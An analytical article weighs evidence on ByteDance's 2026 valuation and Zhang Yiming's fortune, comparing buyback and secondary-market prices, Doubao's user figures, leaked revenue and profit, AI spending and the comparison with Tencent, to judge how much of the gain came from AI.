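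A listing does not seem close either. ByteDance's board concluded in May that the company was unlikely to list soon because its valuation would only increase, according to 钛媒体's *字节跳动4000亿估值回购*. Augment's *A major private-market liquidity story without an IPO*, a newsletter from another firm in the private-share business, cites a Nikkei Asia report that Liang Rubo told staff a listing was "not on the table at this time". Investors who expect to wait until 2030 might reasonably accept $241.35 now even if they believe the shares are worth more.

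In the same letter, ByteDance said it would offer staff in its AI division 300 million shares that track the value of the AI business. These are probably the "Doubao shares" that 凤凰网 described in September, when ByteDance was expanding the scheme and letting some staff swap 20% or 30% of their pay package from cash into the shares. The company had just raised their price from $14.85 in June to $17.02. At that price, 300 million shares would be worth about $5.1 billion.

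The price of Doubao shares is the closest thing to a separate price for ByteDance's AI business. It rose by 14.6% in a little over two months, while the price of ordinary staff shares rose by 5% from April to September. This supports Hoogewerf's view that AI was driving up the company's value, but only weakly, because ByteDance sets both prices and has a reason to show AI staff that their shares are gaining value. Without the total number of Doubao shares, it is also impossible to work out how much of the $400 billion comes from AI.

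### Zhang's fortune at other prices

At ByteDance's buyback price, Zhang's stake is worth about $81 billion, or 540 billion yuan. That is an increase of 15%, rather than 43%, from the 470 billion yuan in Hurun's 2025 list. This estimate and those below use a 20.3% stake and an exchange rate of 6.67 yuan to the dollar.

| ByteDance valuation | Basis | Zhang's fortune | Change from 2025 list, in yuan |
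|---|---|---|---|
| $370 billion | top of HSG's range, January 2026 | $75 billion (500 billion yuan) | +7% |
| $380 billion | staff price on 1 September 2026 | $77 billion (515 billion yuan) | +9% |
| $400 billion | buyback, November 2026 | $81 billion (540 billion yuan) | +15% |
| $495 billion | Hurun, September 2026 | $100 billion (670 billion yuan) | +43% |
| $550 billion | General Atlantic, February 2026 | $112 billion (745 billion yuan) | +58% |
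| $600 billion | Primavera, July 2026 | $122 billion (810 billion yuan) | +73% |

Zhang stays ahead of Zhong Shanshan at all of these prices, but his gain would be about 70 billion yuan instead of 200 billion if ByteDance were valued at $400 billion, and zero at about $347 billion.

Chen Jianhua and Fan Hongwei of Hengli, rather than Zhang, would then have the largest gain on the list. Yicai's figures for them are inconsistent, implying a gain of either 112 billion or 190 billion yuan, but both are well above 70 billion. Their recent success came from building ships, including very large oil tankers, so the year's biggest gain would have had little to do with AI.

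### Is $400 billion too low, or $495 billion too high?

ByteDance may be offering less than its shares are worth in its buybacks, since the money it saves stays in the company for the remaining shareholders, including Zhang. The winning bid in the November 2025 auction was about 45% above that year's buyback price, even though the seller had started from a valuation of $360 billion. Early investors can accept a low price and still make a large profit. General Atlantic first invested when ByteDance was worth about $20 billion, so even at $400 billion its original shares would have risen about twentyfold, ignoring any new shares issued since.

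钛媒体 argued that ByteDance was deliberately keeping the price low to manage shareholders' expectations while heavy spending on AI reduced its profit margin. It attributed the higher prices in secondary sales to the scarcity of the shares and buyers' fear of missing out. Its description of the November offer as a fall from $550 billion to $400 billion is misleading, because ByteDance had never offered $550 billion and its November offer was its highest yet.

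The reported sale closest to Hurun's snapshot date was Primavera's in July, which valued ByteDance at $600 billion. Nasdaq Private Market's estimate on 24 September was $353.54 a share, equivalent to about $586 billion for the company. Augment valued it at $625 billion for the second quarter. All three figures are higher than Hurun's $495 billion, which suggests that Hurun was cautious.

These figures are weaker evidence than they appear. Primavera was moving shares to a continuation fund, and the other two figures are estimates from firms that make money by arranging such trades. On 3 November, Nasdaq Private Market estimated the price at $346.23 a share, but the last trade shown on the same page was at $234, and the highest bid was $260.80, which values the company at about $432 billion. The lowest offer to sell, at $188.50, was below the highest bid. In a normal market those two orders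 would have traded with each other, so some of the quotes may be out of date or have conditions attached.

It is also unclear how many of the expensive deals went through. General Atlantic hoped to complete its sale in March. In April, one of ByteDance's founding members was selling about $900 million of shares, and raised the asking valuation from $550 billion to more than $600 billion as interest grew. The buyers were still negotiating when DigitalToday relayed the South China Morning Post's story. 新浪财经 later cited insiders who said a private transfer earlier in 2026 had valued the company at more than $600 billion. This may have been the same sale.

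HSG's continuation fund reportedly valued ByteDance at about $370 billion. The figure comes from *Oracle Joins ByteDance US JV*, a brief item on the investor news site Rallies, which says the fund closed with $3 billion, with money from Abu Dhabi and Singapore. If this is correct, large investors could buy ByteDance shares at a valuation far below $480 billion only months after the auction. Some US investors in the old fund used the deal to get out, and may have accepted a lower price to do so.

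Augment's newsletter mentioned thinly traded grey-market quotes valuing ByteDance at about $900 billion in June, which would make Zhang worth more than $180 billion. This is the highest figure but the least useful, because a quote does not show that anyone bought a share at that price.

The evidence suggests that valuing ByteDance at $400 billion underprices a small block of shares that several investors want. Hurun's $495 billion valuation is defensible for such a block but probably too high for a stake as large as Zhang's.

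### Selling a fifth of the company

Zhang owns roughly 336 million shares. If ByteDance bought as many shares from him alone each year as it offered to buy from all its investors in November, he would need over 13 years to sell everything.

Outside buyers would also struggle to absorb so many shares. The founding member's $900 million sale involved about 0.15% of the company, and HSG's entire continuation fund was worth about 0.8% of it. Buyers pay high prices for such blocks partly because few shares are available and ByteDance controls who can sell. A sale by Zhang would end that scarcity, and other investors might wonder why the founder wanted to leave.

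A public listing would give Zhang many more potential buyers, though he would still have to sell slowly to avoid pushing the price down. Under the November proposal, ByteDance would not have to list, or offer its outside investors a full exit, until the end of 2030.

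## Who uses ByteDance's AI products, and what the products earn

Share prices do not show how much of ByteDance's value comes from AI. AI can earn the company money in three ways. ByteDance can charge people for Doubao and its other AI apps, or sell advertising and goods inside them. Its cloud-computing unit, Volcano Engine, can sell other companies access to its models and computers. ByteDance can also use AI to choose better videos and advertisements on Douyin and TikTok, which makes its existing business more profitable.

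Hoogewerf's claim that almost all of Zhang's gain came from AI means something different depending on whether that last use counts.

### Assistants, cloud and recommendation

Doubao is free for most people, but every answer takes computing power, whereas one more user on a social network costs almost nothing. ByteDance can recover the cost of computing through subscriptions, or by showing advertisements and taking a commission when someone buys a product that Doubao suggests. Search engines earn money in much the same way, and people are using them less. *QuestMobile发布Q3中国AI应用市场发展报告* (杨, 2026) reported that people were opening search apps 21.7% less often than in August 2025.

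Volcano Engine charges business customers mainly by the token, a chunk of text that a model reads or writes. A carmaker, for example, could send drivers' spoken questions to a ByteDance model and pay for the tokens in each question and answer. Volcano Engine's main costs for this service are chips and electricity.

Recommendation is the oldest of the three. Whenever someone opens Douyin, a model predicts how likely that person is to finish, like or share each of many possible videos, and the app shows those with the best scores. Advertising works similarly:

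expected income from showing an ad = payment per click × probability of a click

Suppose one advertiser pays 2 yuan a click and 1% of viewers would click, while another pays 1 yuan and 3% would click. The first ad earns ByteDance an average of 0.02 yuan each time it appears, and the second earns 0.03. If the model wrongly predicts that only 1% will click on the second ad, ByteDance shows the first one and earns a third less than it could have. ByteDance shows ads billions of times a day, so small improvements in prediction are worth a lot of money.

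ByteDance has worked this way since it launched Toutiao. If all recommendation counts as AI, nearly all of Zhang's fortune came from AI in 2024 as well, yet Hoogewerf said that year that the list had no significant AI entrepreneurs. He evidently meant something newer. He may have meant only Doubao and the cloud business, or he may also have included any extra income the latest models have brought to Douyin and TikTok. Including that income would be reasonable, but it is hard to measure. ByteDance could compare users who get the new system with users who get the old one, but outsiders cannot separate the extra income from total advertising sales.

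### Doubao's 419 million users

Doubao had 419 million monthly active users in September 2026, according to the Beijing data firm QuestMobile. The reported growth over the year was 143.6%, which implies about 172 million users in September 2025. The next two apps, Alibaba's Qwen and DeepSeek, together had 138 million fewer users than Doubao.

The March figures in this table come from 新浪网's *豆包月活3.45亿一家独大！稳居AI应用榜首* (2026), and the mid-2026 figures come from TechNode's *China's AI-native apps reach 499 million monthly active users* (2026). All are originally from QuestMobile.

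| Monthly active users | Doubao | Qwen | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | 345 million | 166 million | 127 million |
| Mid-2026 | 382 million | 167 million | 130 million |
| September 2026 | 419 million | 158 million | 123 million |

Doubao gained about 173 million users in the six months to March and 74 million in the next six. It is still growing while its two closest rivals shrink, but its fastest growth ended before ByteDance shares reached most of their highest prices of the year.

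Many people use more than one assistant. The three apps' user counts for September add up to 700 million, but QuestMobile counted only 546 million users of standalone AI apps. More than three quarters of those people opened Doubao at least once that month.

Doubao also has a more regular audience than Qwen. On 30 September it had 181 million daily users, 43% of its monthly total, while Qwen had 29 million, or 18%. Monthly totals include people who tried an app only once, so the daily figures are better evidence that people use Doubao regularly.

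凤凰网's *机构：豆包上半年月活超3.8亿，跻身全网APP前16* (2026) ranked Doubao 16th among all Chinese apps in the first half of the year, with more than 380 million monthly users. WeChat led with 1.154 billion, and Douyin came second with 1.029 billion.

### What QuestMobile counts

Firms like QuestMobile generally observe a sample of devices in China and scale up the results to the whole population. QuestMobile advertises more than 160 indicators, including downloads, installations and removals, but its database descriptions don't give the sample size or the scaling method. If the sample contained too many young people in large cities, for instance, QuestMobile would probably overstate Doubao's audience. Its estimates of Doubao's growth are more reliable than its estimates of the audience's size, provided it makes the same errors each time.

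QuestMobile has no obvious reason to favour ByteDance. Its *Company Profile* lists ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba among the companies that use its data, so favouring one customer would annoy others.

The 419 million covers only the Doubao app. QuestMobile separately counts the AI functions that companies build into other apps, which had 639 million monthly users in September, and those that phone makers install on their devices, which had 783 million. Both totals are larger than the 546 million for standalone AI apps. The largest phone maker's product in 杨's account, an OPPO feature that suggests actions without being asked, had 115 million users, far fewer than Doubao. Doubao is therefore the most used AI assistant if an assistant means an app that people choose to open, but far more people in China use AI in other forms.

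iResearch, a rival firm, measures use differently. Its *2026年4月中国头部AI用户行为月报* (2026) combines use of each company's app and website with individuals' direct use of its models through an API (a connection that lets other software call on a model). It publishes the result as an index in which the average company on the list scores 100, so the figures can be used to compare companies but not to confirm how many people use Doubao.

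*Beijing's AI Sector Attracts Over 95 Billion Yuan in Financing* (Beijing Municipal Government, 2026) reports that Doubao had over 382 million monthly users in the first half of the year. The figure is the same as QuestMobile's and probably came from there.

### More users, but hardly more use

The average Doubao user opened the app 72 times in September and spent 132.5 minutes in it. DeepSeek users opened their app less often but spent slightly more time in it, 136.7 minutes, according to 金融界's *豆包、DeepSeek分居月人均使用频次和时长首位，QuestMobile报告称AI入口大战接近尾声* (2026). Tencent's Yuanbao averaged 38.7 uses per user, and Qwen averaged fewer than 20.

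Since June, however, time per Doubao user had fallen by 7.8% and the number of uses by 6.1%, while both had risen for DeepSeek. Multiplying Doubao's users by their average time gives about 925 million hours in September, compared with between 915 and 950 million in June. The June figure depends on whether QuestMobile's mid-year count of 382 million users was for May or June, on which reports differ. Doubao gained tens of millions of users over the summer, but the total time people in China spent on it stayed about the same.

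QuestMobile interpreted the decline across AI apps favourably, as a natural filtering of users after enthusiasm for AI agents faded. Alternatively, the newest users may need an assistant less than early adopters did. In either case, Doubao's growth now looks faster than it is when judged by user numbers alone.

People also spend far less time on Doubao than on ByteDance's video apps. Doubao's monthly and daily figures imply about 10 minutes of use a day for each person who opens it. Users of ByteDance's short-drama app Hongguo averaged 125 minutes a day in February. China's 1.28 billion mobile internet users spent an average of 189.8 hours on their phones in September, according to 东方财富网's *市场研究机构：9月红果用户数量超越豆包* (2026). That comes to 243 billion hours, of which Doubao accounted for about 0.4%.

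People spent 13.3 billion more hours in short-drama apps that month than a year earlier, and 5.7 billion more in short-video apps, while AI apps from all companies together gained just under 1 billion hours. Hongguo overtook Doubao in monthly users in September.

Time spent is an imperfect measure of an assistant, because a good one saves people time. Advertisers may also pay more to reach someone who has just asked which washing machine to buy than someone watching a drama. But ByteDance has made most of its money by selling advertisements shown to viewers, and most of the increase in viewing time has been unrelated to Doubao.

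### The argument over "ByteDance time"

On 26 October, the day before Hurun published its list, the journalist Qin Shuo, a founder of the newspaper China Business News, argued that the Chinese internet was passing from Tencent's era to "ByteDance time". He relied on a Nomura report about the 50 biggest apps, which used QuestMobile data. ByteDance's share of the time spent on those apps rose from 33.6% to 40.9% in the year to July 2026, while Tencent's fell by nearly two percentage points, 凤凰网 reported.

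Li Liang, a vice-president of Douyin Group, called the phrase utter nonsense the next evening, according to 千龙网's *红果短剧辟谣“年入400亿”，抖音集团李亮：腾讯短剧增速远超红果* (2026). Li argued that only messaging has a stable leader, because people stay where their friends are, and that no company can count on staying first in short video or short drama. He said that Tencent's products in both fields were growing far faster than Douyin and Hongguo, and that messaging, games, shopping and music also took up a great deal of people's time.

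Li did not dispute Nomura's numbers, and his point about growth does not contradict them. A service that goes from 1% of people's time to 2% has grown by 100%, while ByteDance's rise from 33.6% to 40.9% is growth of only 22%, even though ByteDance gained far more time. His claim that such leads can vanish is better supported, because ByteDance itself took first place from Tencent in only a few years. ByteDance also has a reason to play down its position, since press reports that it is dominant may attract the government's attention.

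Qin replied that the phrase merely summed up a share of over 40%, and gave the August figures of 41.8% for ByteDance and 28.6% for Tencent. Two days after his first reply, Li suggested that interested parties had insisted on the phrase. He pointed out that Qin had spoken at an unnamed company's event for creators on 23 October, praised one of its dramas a day later, and edited two books with Tencent's authorisation, as 凤凰网 reported. None of this shows that Tencent had any part in the essay, and its involvement would not change the essay's figures.

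Hongguo denied reports that the app was earning about 40 billion yuan a year, but did not publish its own figure. It said that most of its income went to creators, copyright guarantees and support for good programmes.

The argument matters for Zhang's fortune because almost all of ByteDance's lead in the time people spend on its apps comes from video. If investors paid more for the company because of that lead, they were paying for AI only in the sense that a recommendation system chooses what people watch.

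### Seed's models and the tokens they process

ByteDance's newer AI businesses all use the Seed team's models. If the team's language models do trail those of other Chinese laboratories, as employees said, Doubao's lead must owe much to something else, such as an easy-to-use app or ByteDance's ability to promote it on Douyin.

Model quality probably matters more for Volcano Engine, because companies that buy tokens can easily test and switch suppliers, and they have many to choose from. In one week in April 2026, Alibaba, Moonshot (the maker of Kimi), Xiaomi, Tencent and DeepSeek all released or updated models, according to iResearch.

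Seed's video model, which has a better reputation within the company, could also make ByteDance's drama business cheaper to run. Li Liang, who was promoting his own company's products, said that AI would let makers of short dramas produce historical and science-fiction scenes that are expensive to film, and predicted that their work would rival Hollywood films within a few years. If he is right, some of the income from AI will be counted as income from Hongguo.

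Sinolytics, a consultancy, noted in the spring that daily use of ByteDance's models had passed 100 trillion tokens in less than two years. Beijing's government put the average at more than 180 trillion a day for the first half of 2026 and called Doubao's lead overwhelming, though it did not state a market share.

Chatting in the Doubao app can account for only a small part of the 180 trillion daily tokens. Spread over 181 million daily users, that is about a million tokens per person, the equivalent of several long novels and far more than anyone gets through in 10 minutes. Models reread the conversation before each reply and may also read web pages, which multiplies the tokens, but hardly to that extent. Most of the tokens probably come from business customers, software agents that work on their own for long periods, and ByteDance's own apps. The last of these bring in no cloud revenue,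 so the total doesn't measure how much Volcano Engine sells.

Prices also fluctuate. iResearch reported that in April nearly all Chinese suppliers raised prices for access to their models, and that DeepSeek then cut its prices sharply. When prices fall, a supplier can process twice as many tokens without earning more.

### How much money AI brings in

The best available figure for ByteDance's direct income from AI is the $4 billion that Stanciuc reported in 2026, the most of any Chinese company. The Information put ByteDance's total revenue for the first half of the year at about $120 billion, according to 巴. AI brought in about 3% of ByteDance's revenue if the company earned the $4 billion in six months, or less than 2% if it took a year.

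Hurun's figures imply that ByteDance's value rose by about $165 billion in a year, roughly 40 times that $4 billion. Investors sometimes pay such prices for a very fast-growing business, but they are then paying for income they expect in later years. If AI means only the apps and the cloud, Hoogewerf's claim can be true only as a statement about those expectations.

Subscriptions are one source of that future income. ByteDance has added a paid version of Doubao, aimed largely at office work. The number of users has held up since then, which suggests that the change did not drive people away, but it doesn't show how many pay. At an illustrative price of 50 yuan a month, ByteDance would need about 11 million subscribers, under 3% of Doubao's monthly users, to earn $1 billion a year.

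ByteDance faces strong competition in office work. Tencent's WorkBuddy, an agent that carries out office tasks, had 32 million users in September, compared with 9.8 million for Baidu's equivalent and 7.9 million for Alibaba's. ByteDance's agent is built into Lark, its office software, so the agent can access a company's messages, calendars and documents. Companies that already use Lark have a good reason to choose it, but others would have to move their work to Lark first.

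Shopping and services are at an earlier stage. 杨 reported that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent are each trying to let people ask a question, place an order and pay without leaving the company's own products. ByteDance's advantage is its large shopping business on Douyin, while Alibaba and Tencent have Alipay and WeChat, which people already use to pay for almost everything. QuestMobile considers turning attention into transactions the real test for the leading AI apps, which suggests that none has passed it yet.

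The cost to ByteDance of processing 180 trillion tokens a day is hard to measure. At one yuan per million tokens, it would be 180 million yuan a day, or about 66 billion yuan ($10 billion) a year. The true rate could be well below one yuan, because models can process repeated text cheaply, or above it for difficult tasks. Paying customers cover part of the cost, but Doubao's free users don't, so a larger audience for Doubao reduces ByteDance's profit until users or advertisers pay. Sinolytics saw the growing cost of computing as the reason leaders like Doubao were moving towards subscriptions.

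### Hurun's value for the Doubao brand

Hurun valued the Doubao brand at 8.5 billion yuan ($1.26 billion) and the Douyin brand at 300 billion yuan in a ranking published a week before the snapshot date for its rich list. Doubao came first among eight Chinese AI brands, according to China Daily's *AI-generated content emerges as industry on China brands list* (2026). Douyin tied with WeChat as the most valuable brand of any private Chinese company.

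Douyin's brand was worth 35 times as much as Doubao's. A brand value is an estimate of what a name is worth, not the business behind it. Valuers commonly ask how much extra people pay, or how many more of them buy, because of the name, or what another company would pay to use it. Apple's brand was worth 1.3 trillion yuan on the same list, about $195 billion, while the stock market valued the whole company at several trillion dollars. Doubao's brand value equals less than 1% of the trillion yuan by which ByteDance's value had risen, but this figure from Hoogewerf's own institute doesn't necessarily contradict his claim.

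This approach gives a low figure for almost any free, new product. Doubao earns little income that its name could increase, even if investors expect a great deal later. The brand's value also excludes most of what Volcano Engine sells and anything that AI adds to Douyin, because better recommendations there would raise the value of Douyin's name instead.

ByteDance planned to offer its AI staff 300 million Doubao shares, worth about 34 billion yuan at the company's own price. That is four times Hurun's value for the brand, and the shares may represent only part of the AI business.

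## ByteDance's accounts and the causes of its higher valuation

ByteDance's revenue grew by about 30% in the first half of 2026, to about $120 billion, but its net profit fell slightly, to about $20 billion, as it spent more on AI. Investors were meanwhile paying more for its shares, perhaps because they expected AI to raise profits later, as Hoogewerf's claim implies. They could also have been responding to sales growth or to the settlement of TikTok's future in the United States.

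ByteDance does not publish its accounts, as Jiang pointed out in the South China Morning Post, so all these figures come from leaks. The Information's *ByteDance’s First-Half Profit Drops to $20 Billion, Weighed Down by AI Spending* relied on three people who knew the first-half results, and most other reports repeat it.

### Revenue and profit since 2023

董's *字节跳动上半年营收直追Meta，但受AI投入拖累，利润降至200亿美元* summarised the leak and gave totals for 2025. The 2024 figures come from Bloomberg's *TikTok Drives ByteDance’s 29% Growth While China Business Slows* (2025), and the 2023 profit margin comes from 凤凰网科技's *因加大AI投入，字节跳动2026上半年净利润下降* (2026). The other figures for 2023 and the first half of 2025 follow from the growth rates in these reports.

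| Period | Revenue | Net profit | Net margin | Revenue from abroad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | about $120 billion | about $31 billion | 26% | about 20% |
| 2024 | $155 billion | about $33 billion | 21% | 25% |
| First half of 2025 | about $92 billion | about $21 billion | about 23% | not reported |
| 2025 | about $200 billion | $42 billion | 21% | about 30% |
| First half of 2026 | about $120 billion | about $20 billion | 16.7% | over 30% |

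Subtracting ByteDance's first-half figures from those for all of 2025 gives a second-half profit of about $21 billion on revenue of $108 billion, a margin of 19%. Over three half-years, the company's margin fell from about 23% to 19% and then 17%, while its profit stayed close to $20 billion in each.

The 2025 profit is much less certain than the table suggests, because reports range from under $10 billion to $50 billion. In December 2025, Bloomberg's *TikTok Owner ByteDance on Track for $50 Billion Profit in 2025* (2025) reported that the company had earned about $40 billion in nine months. In April 2026, several Chinese news outlets reported that the year's profit had fallen by more than 70%, which would leave less than $10 billion. Lv's *ByteDance’s Annual Profit Tumbles Over 70% on TikTok Owner's AI Investment* (2026) attributed the fall to AI investment. The $42 billion figure, an increase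 of 27%, appeared only in September.

Douyin vice-president Li Liang disputed the explanation for the 70% fall in profit. Caixin's *Tech Brief (April 21)* (2026) reports that he attributed the fall mainly to changes in the value of preferred shares and the cost of staff options, and said profit had otherwise grown. The Standard's *ByteDance profit plunges over 70pc in 2025 on surging AI spending* describes a post in which he said the figure followed International Financial Reporting Standards.

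Under those standards, a company often has to treat preferred shares as a debt to the investors who own them. When the company becomes more valuable, the debt grows, and the company records the increase as a loss. If preferred shares made up half of ByteDance, for instance, a $60 billion rise in its value would reduce its reported profit by $30 billion without costing it any cash. That $30 billion is roughly the difference between $42 billion and the profit left after a 70% fall. The rise in value that made Zhang richer could therefore have reduced ByteDance's reported profit, and $42 billion is the better guide to how the business did.

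Bloomberg's figure of $40 billion for nine months is harder to reconcile with $42 billion for the year. ByteDance earned at most $22 billion in the first half, since its first-half profit a year later was $20 billion, a single-digit percentage lower. If all these figures are right, it earned at least $18 billion in the third quarter and only about $2 billion in the fourth. But such a profitable third quarter is unlikely, because the Securities Times reported a sharp increase in AI spending in both quarters, according to CnTechPost's *ByteDance 2025 profit plunges over 70% as AI spending surges* (2026). Bloomberg's sources probably used a different definition of profit.

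### Where the growth came from

ByteDance's revenue grew by nearly 20% in China and nearly 50% abroad in 2025, according to Caixin's *ByteDance's Profit Plunges 70% on Aggressive AI Spending* (2026). Applying these rates to Bloomberg's 2024 figures gives about $139 billion in China and $58 billion abroad, a total close to the $200 billion in the later leak. Sacra, which researches private companies, quotes the same growth rates but estimates only $186 billion, so its total is probably too low.

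Overseas business provided nearly half of the year's growth, although it had started at a quarter of revenue. In *ByteDance's global e-commerce push lifts revenue as AI costs mount*, Cheng named TikTok's shopping service, TikTok Shop, as the main driver. The value of goods sold there rose by nearly 70% in 2025. 钛媒体 put sales for the first half of 2026 at $50.3 billion, up 92%, and said U.S. sales more than doubled to $11.8 billion.

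Estimates of TikTok Shop's size differ. 凤凰网科技 puts its 2025 sales at nearly $100 billion. Another estimate has sales growing 92% to $50.3 billion in the first half of 2026, which implies only about $26 billion in the first half of 2025. If both were right, sales in the second half of 2025 would have been about $74 billion. The two estimates probably count different things, but both show very fast growth.

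Most of this money goes to the sellers. If ByteDance kept an illustrative 8% of the $50.3 billion as commission, it would earn $4 billion, about 3% of its revenue for the half-year. Sellers also buy advertisements to attract customers, so shopping adds more to revenue than commissions alone. The leaks don't separate advertising revenue from shopping revenue, which would be hard to do even with full accounts.

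Douyin is still ByteDance's largest source of revenue. Li Liang said that growth in its shopping business slowed in the second half of 2025 and that this, along with investment in new businesses, reduced the company's operating margin. AI is therefore not the only reason ByteDance became less profitable, though it is the main one in most reports.

Short dramas account for little of the growth. Hongguo denied earning 40 billion yuan a year, but even that would be about $6 billion, or 2.5% of ByteDance's revenue at its first-half pace. If that income had doubled in a year, as its audience did, it would have added $3 billion to the company's total growth of about $55 billion.

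Direct income from AI was also small. ByteDance's revenue in the first half of 2026 was about $28 billion higher than a year earlier. AI probably provided less than 14% of that increase, which would be its share if the company had earned all of its reported $4 billion from AI in those six months and none in the same months of 2025.

But AI income may be growing quickly. DoNews reported in June that Seedance 2.0, ByteDance's video-generation model, brought in more than 1 billion yuan ($150 million) in a single month. At that rate, it would earn $1.8 billion a year.

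AI may also have increased advertising sales through better targeting. But ByteDance's revenue grew by 29% in both 2024 and 2025, and by about 30% in the first half of 2026. If newer AI models had greatly improved its advertising, growth would normally have sped up. The accounts don't show whether the models prevented a slowdown instead.

### Chips, data centres and borrowing

ByteDance planned to spend up to $70 billion on AI infrastructure in 2026, according to DoNews's *消息称字节跳动今年计划最高支出 700 亿美元* (2026). The May report put possible capital expenditure at 400 to 500 billion yuan ($60 billion to $75 billion) and said that some of the money would come from 2025 profits. Even $60 billion is about one and a half times what ByteDance earned that year ($42 billion).

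A company spreads its capital expenditure over the years it expects the equipment to last, which accountants call depreciation, rather than subtracting it all from profit at once. If ByteDance spends $70 billion on equipment that lasts five years, its profit will be $14 billion lower in each of those years. Buildings last longer, so the true figure may be somewhat smaller. Most of the 2026 spending cannot have affected the first-half results, and depreciation will reduce profit by more from 2027 even if ByteDance stops expanding.

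In September ByteDance arranged a $29.6 billion bank loan, the largest in its history. 新浪财经 reported that the loan was for operations, and 董 expected part of it to go towards AI infrastructure. The loan plus a year's profit of about $40 billion comes to roughly $70 billion, which equals the maximum planned spending. But ByteDance has other expenses, such as the $6 billion buyback from investors, so it might have to borrow again to fund the full plan.

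The loan gave ByteDance $29.6 billion in cash and an equal debt, so it does not directly explain the higher valuation. Shareholders gain only if the company earns more from the money than it pays in interest.

US export controls also limit ByteDance's plans by restricting the advanced chips that Chinese companies can buy. ByteDance has been trying to buy as many of the available chips as it can, 董 reported, and is designing its own chip for inference (running a finished model to answer users' requests). This chip could reduce the cost of serving Doubao's users, but ByteDance would still need powerful chips to train new models.

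Chinese companies can also use chips without importing them, by renting computing power in data centres abroad. On 19 November 2026 a US rule took effect that requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explained in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). ByteDance doesn't disclose how much computing power it rents abroad, so the rule's effect on the company is unclear. If it had to rent less, its expenses might fall and its profit rise at first, but its models would probably improve more slowly.

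The rule came too late to affect Hurun's estimate or the terms of the November buyback, but it may affect later share prices. It threatens ByteDance's AI business far more than Douyin or TikTok's shopping service, so if it caused a large fall in the share price, that would suggest AI had been a large part of the company's value.

### Profit times the earnings multiple

Writing a company's value as profit times its earnings multiple helps to separate what ByteDance earned from what investors expected:

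value = yearly profit × earnings multiple

Hurun's figures imply that ByteDance was worth about $330 billion in September 2025 and $495 billion a year later. The buyback price gives about the same value for 2025 but only $400 billion for 2026. The ratio of each valuation to profit depends on which twelve months of profit are used. For the year to June 2025, the profit in the table includes half of ByteDance's 2024 profit as an estimate for the second half of 2024.

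| Measure of yearly profit | Profit in 2025 | Profit in 2026 | Multiple at $330 billion, 2025 | Multiple at $495 billion, 2026 | Multiple at $400 billion, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last full calendar year | $33 billion | $42 billion | 10.0 | 11.8 | 9.5 |
| Twelve months to June | $37.5 billion | $41 billion | 8.8 | 12.1 | 9.8 |
| First half, doubled | $42 billion | $40 billion | 7.9 | 12.4 | 10.0 |

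If one estimates annual profit by doubling the first-half figure, the whole gain in ByteDance's valuation came from a higher multiple of profit. At the 2025 multiple, the company would have been worth about $314 billion in 2026, $16 billion less than before. Investors' higher expectations made up for that drop and added another $165 billion.

Calendar-year figures give a very different result. Profit rose from $33 billion in 2024 to $42 billion in 2025. At an unchanged multiple, this would have raised ByteDance's value to $420 billion. That increase is more than half of the gain at Hurun's valuation. At the buyback valuation, the multiple fell because profit grew faster than value.

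The twelve months to June are probably the best basis, because they include the newest results and don't depend on the second half of the year resembling the first. On that basis, higher profit explains about $31 billion of the $165 billion gain at Hurun's valuation, and the higher multiple explains the remaining $134 billion, or four-fifths. At a valuation of $400 billion, the gain is $70 billion, and the higher multiple explains just over half of it.

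Zhang's gain came mostly from higher expectations if Hurun's valuation is right, but that is much less clear if ByteDance's own price is right. In either case, the multiple doesn't show what investors expected, because it rises when they expect faster growth from any of ByteDance's businesses and also when they see less risk.

### Explaining the rise without AI

Profit also understates how well ByteDance's older businesses did, because the company used their earnings to pay for AI. Revenue is less affected by that spending. If ByteDance's value had risen by 30%, in line with its revenue, it would have been worth about $429 billion in 2026. That would account for $99 billion of the gain at Hurun's valuation and leave $66 billion for other causes. At a valuation of $400 billion, revenue growth would account for the whole gain, because the company's value rose by a smaller percentage than its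 revenue.

The calculation treats the fall in ByteDance's margin as temporary. If the margin had stayed at its level of a year earlier, the company would have earned about $27 billion in the first half instead of $20 billion. Investors who ignore the missing $7 billion must believe the AI spending will eventually pay for itself. The calculation also assumes that all sales are equally valuable, but overseas e-commerce may be less profitable than advertising on Douyin.

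TikTok's American settlement could account for some of the remaining $66 billion. In January 2026 ByteDance sold 80% of TikTok's US data-security business to a joint venture under American control and kept the operations that bring in revenue, 董 reported. When Bloomberg reduced its discount for the risk to TikTok, that alone made Zhang's stake 20% more valuable in its estimate. If the 2025 valuation had contained a discount like Bloomberg's, growth in revenue and the smaller discount would together have raised ByteDance's value to about $515 billion:

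$330 billion × 1.30 × 1.20 = $515 billion

That is more than Hurun's $495 billion, without any premium for AI.

But the American settlement alone seems unlikely to explain a 20% increase. 钛媒体 gave TikTok's expected US advertising revenue for 2026 as $13.4 billion, about 5% of what ByteDance would earn in a year at its current growth rate. (The article describes this as growth of 27.9% from $11.8 billion, but it is 14%.) Even counting US shopping revenue, losing the American business would probably not have reduced ByteDance's value by a fifth. Investors may have feared that other governments would follow a US ban, or that a dispute with Washington would make it harder to sell their shares.

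ByteDance was also cheap compared with its American rival Meta. Meta's revenue in the first half of 2026 was $117 billion, slightly less than ByteDance's, and grew at the same rate. Yet the stock market valued Meta at about $1.7 trillion, while CapLight, a firm that tracks secondary sales, put ByteDance at $630 billion. At Hurun's valuation, ByteDance is worth about 2.1 times its yearly revenue, compared with about 7.3 times for Meta. Investors have reason to pay less for ByteDance because it is unlisted and exposed to two governments that distrust each other. If investors had become even slightly less worried about these risks, ByteDance's value could have risen by tens of billions of dollars with no change in its business.

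### The comparison with Tencent

Tencent's value fell, so a general rise in the shares of Chinese internet companies doesn't explain ByteDance's gain in 2026. Ma Huateng, Tencent's founder, lost 119 billion yuan, or about 26%, and ended the year with 346 billion. 凤凰网 reported that Tencent's games, advertising and financial services remained steady but that investors in Hong Kong valued the company less highly, which means a lower multiple in the calculation above.

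Tencent also invests in AI, including its Yuanbao assistant and WorkBuddy office agent. An AI business was evidently not enough to raise a Chinese internet company's value that year. 巴 noted that Ding Lei, founder of the games company NetEase, also lost 14% of his fortune.

If Ma's fortune moved in line with Tencent's shares, Tencent was worth about 4.3 trillion yuan in September 2025. ByteDance was then worth about 2.3 trillion by Hurun's figures, little more than half as much. A year later the two companies were worth almost the same.

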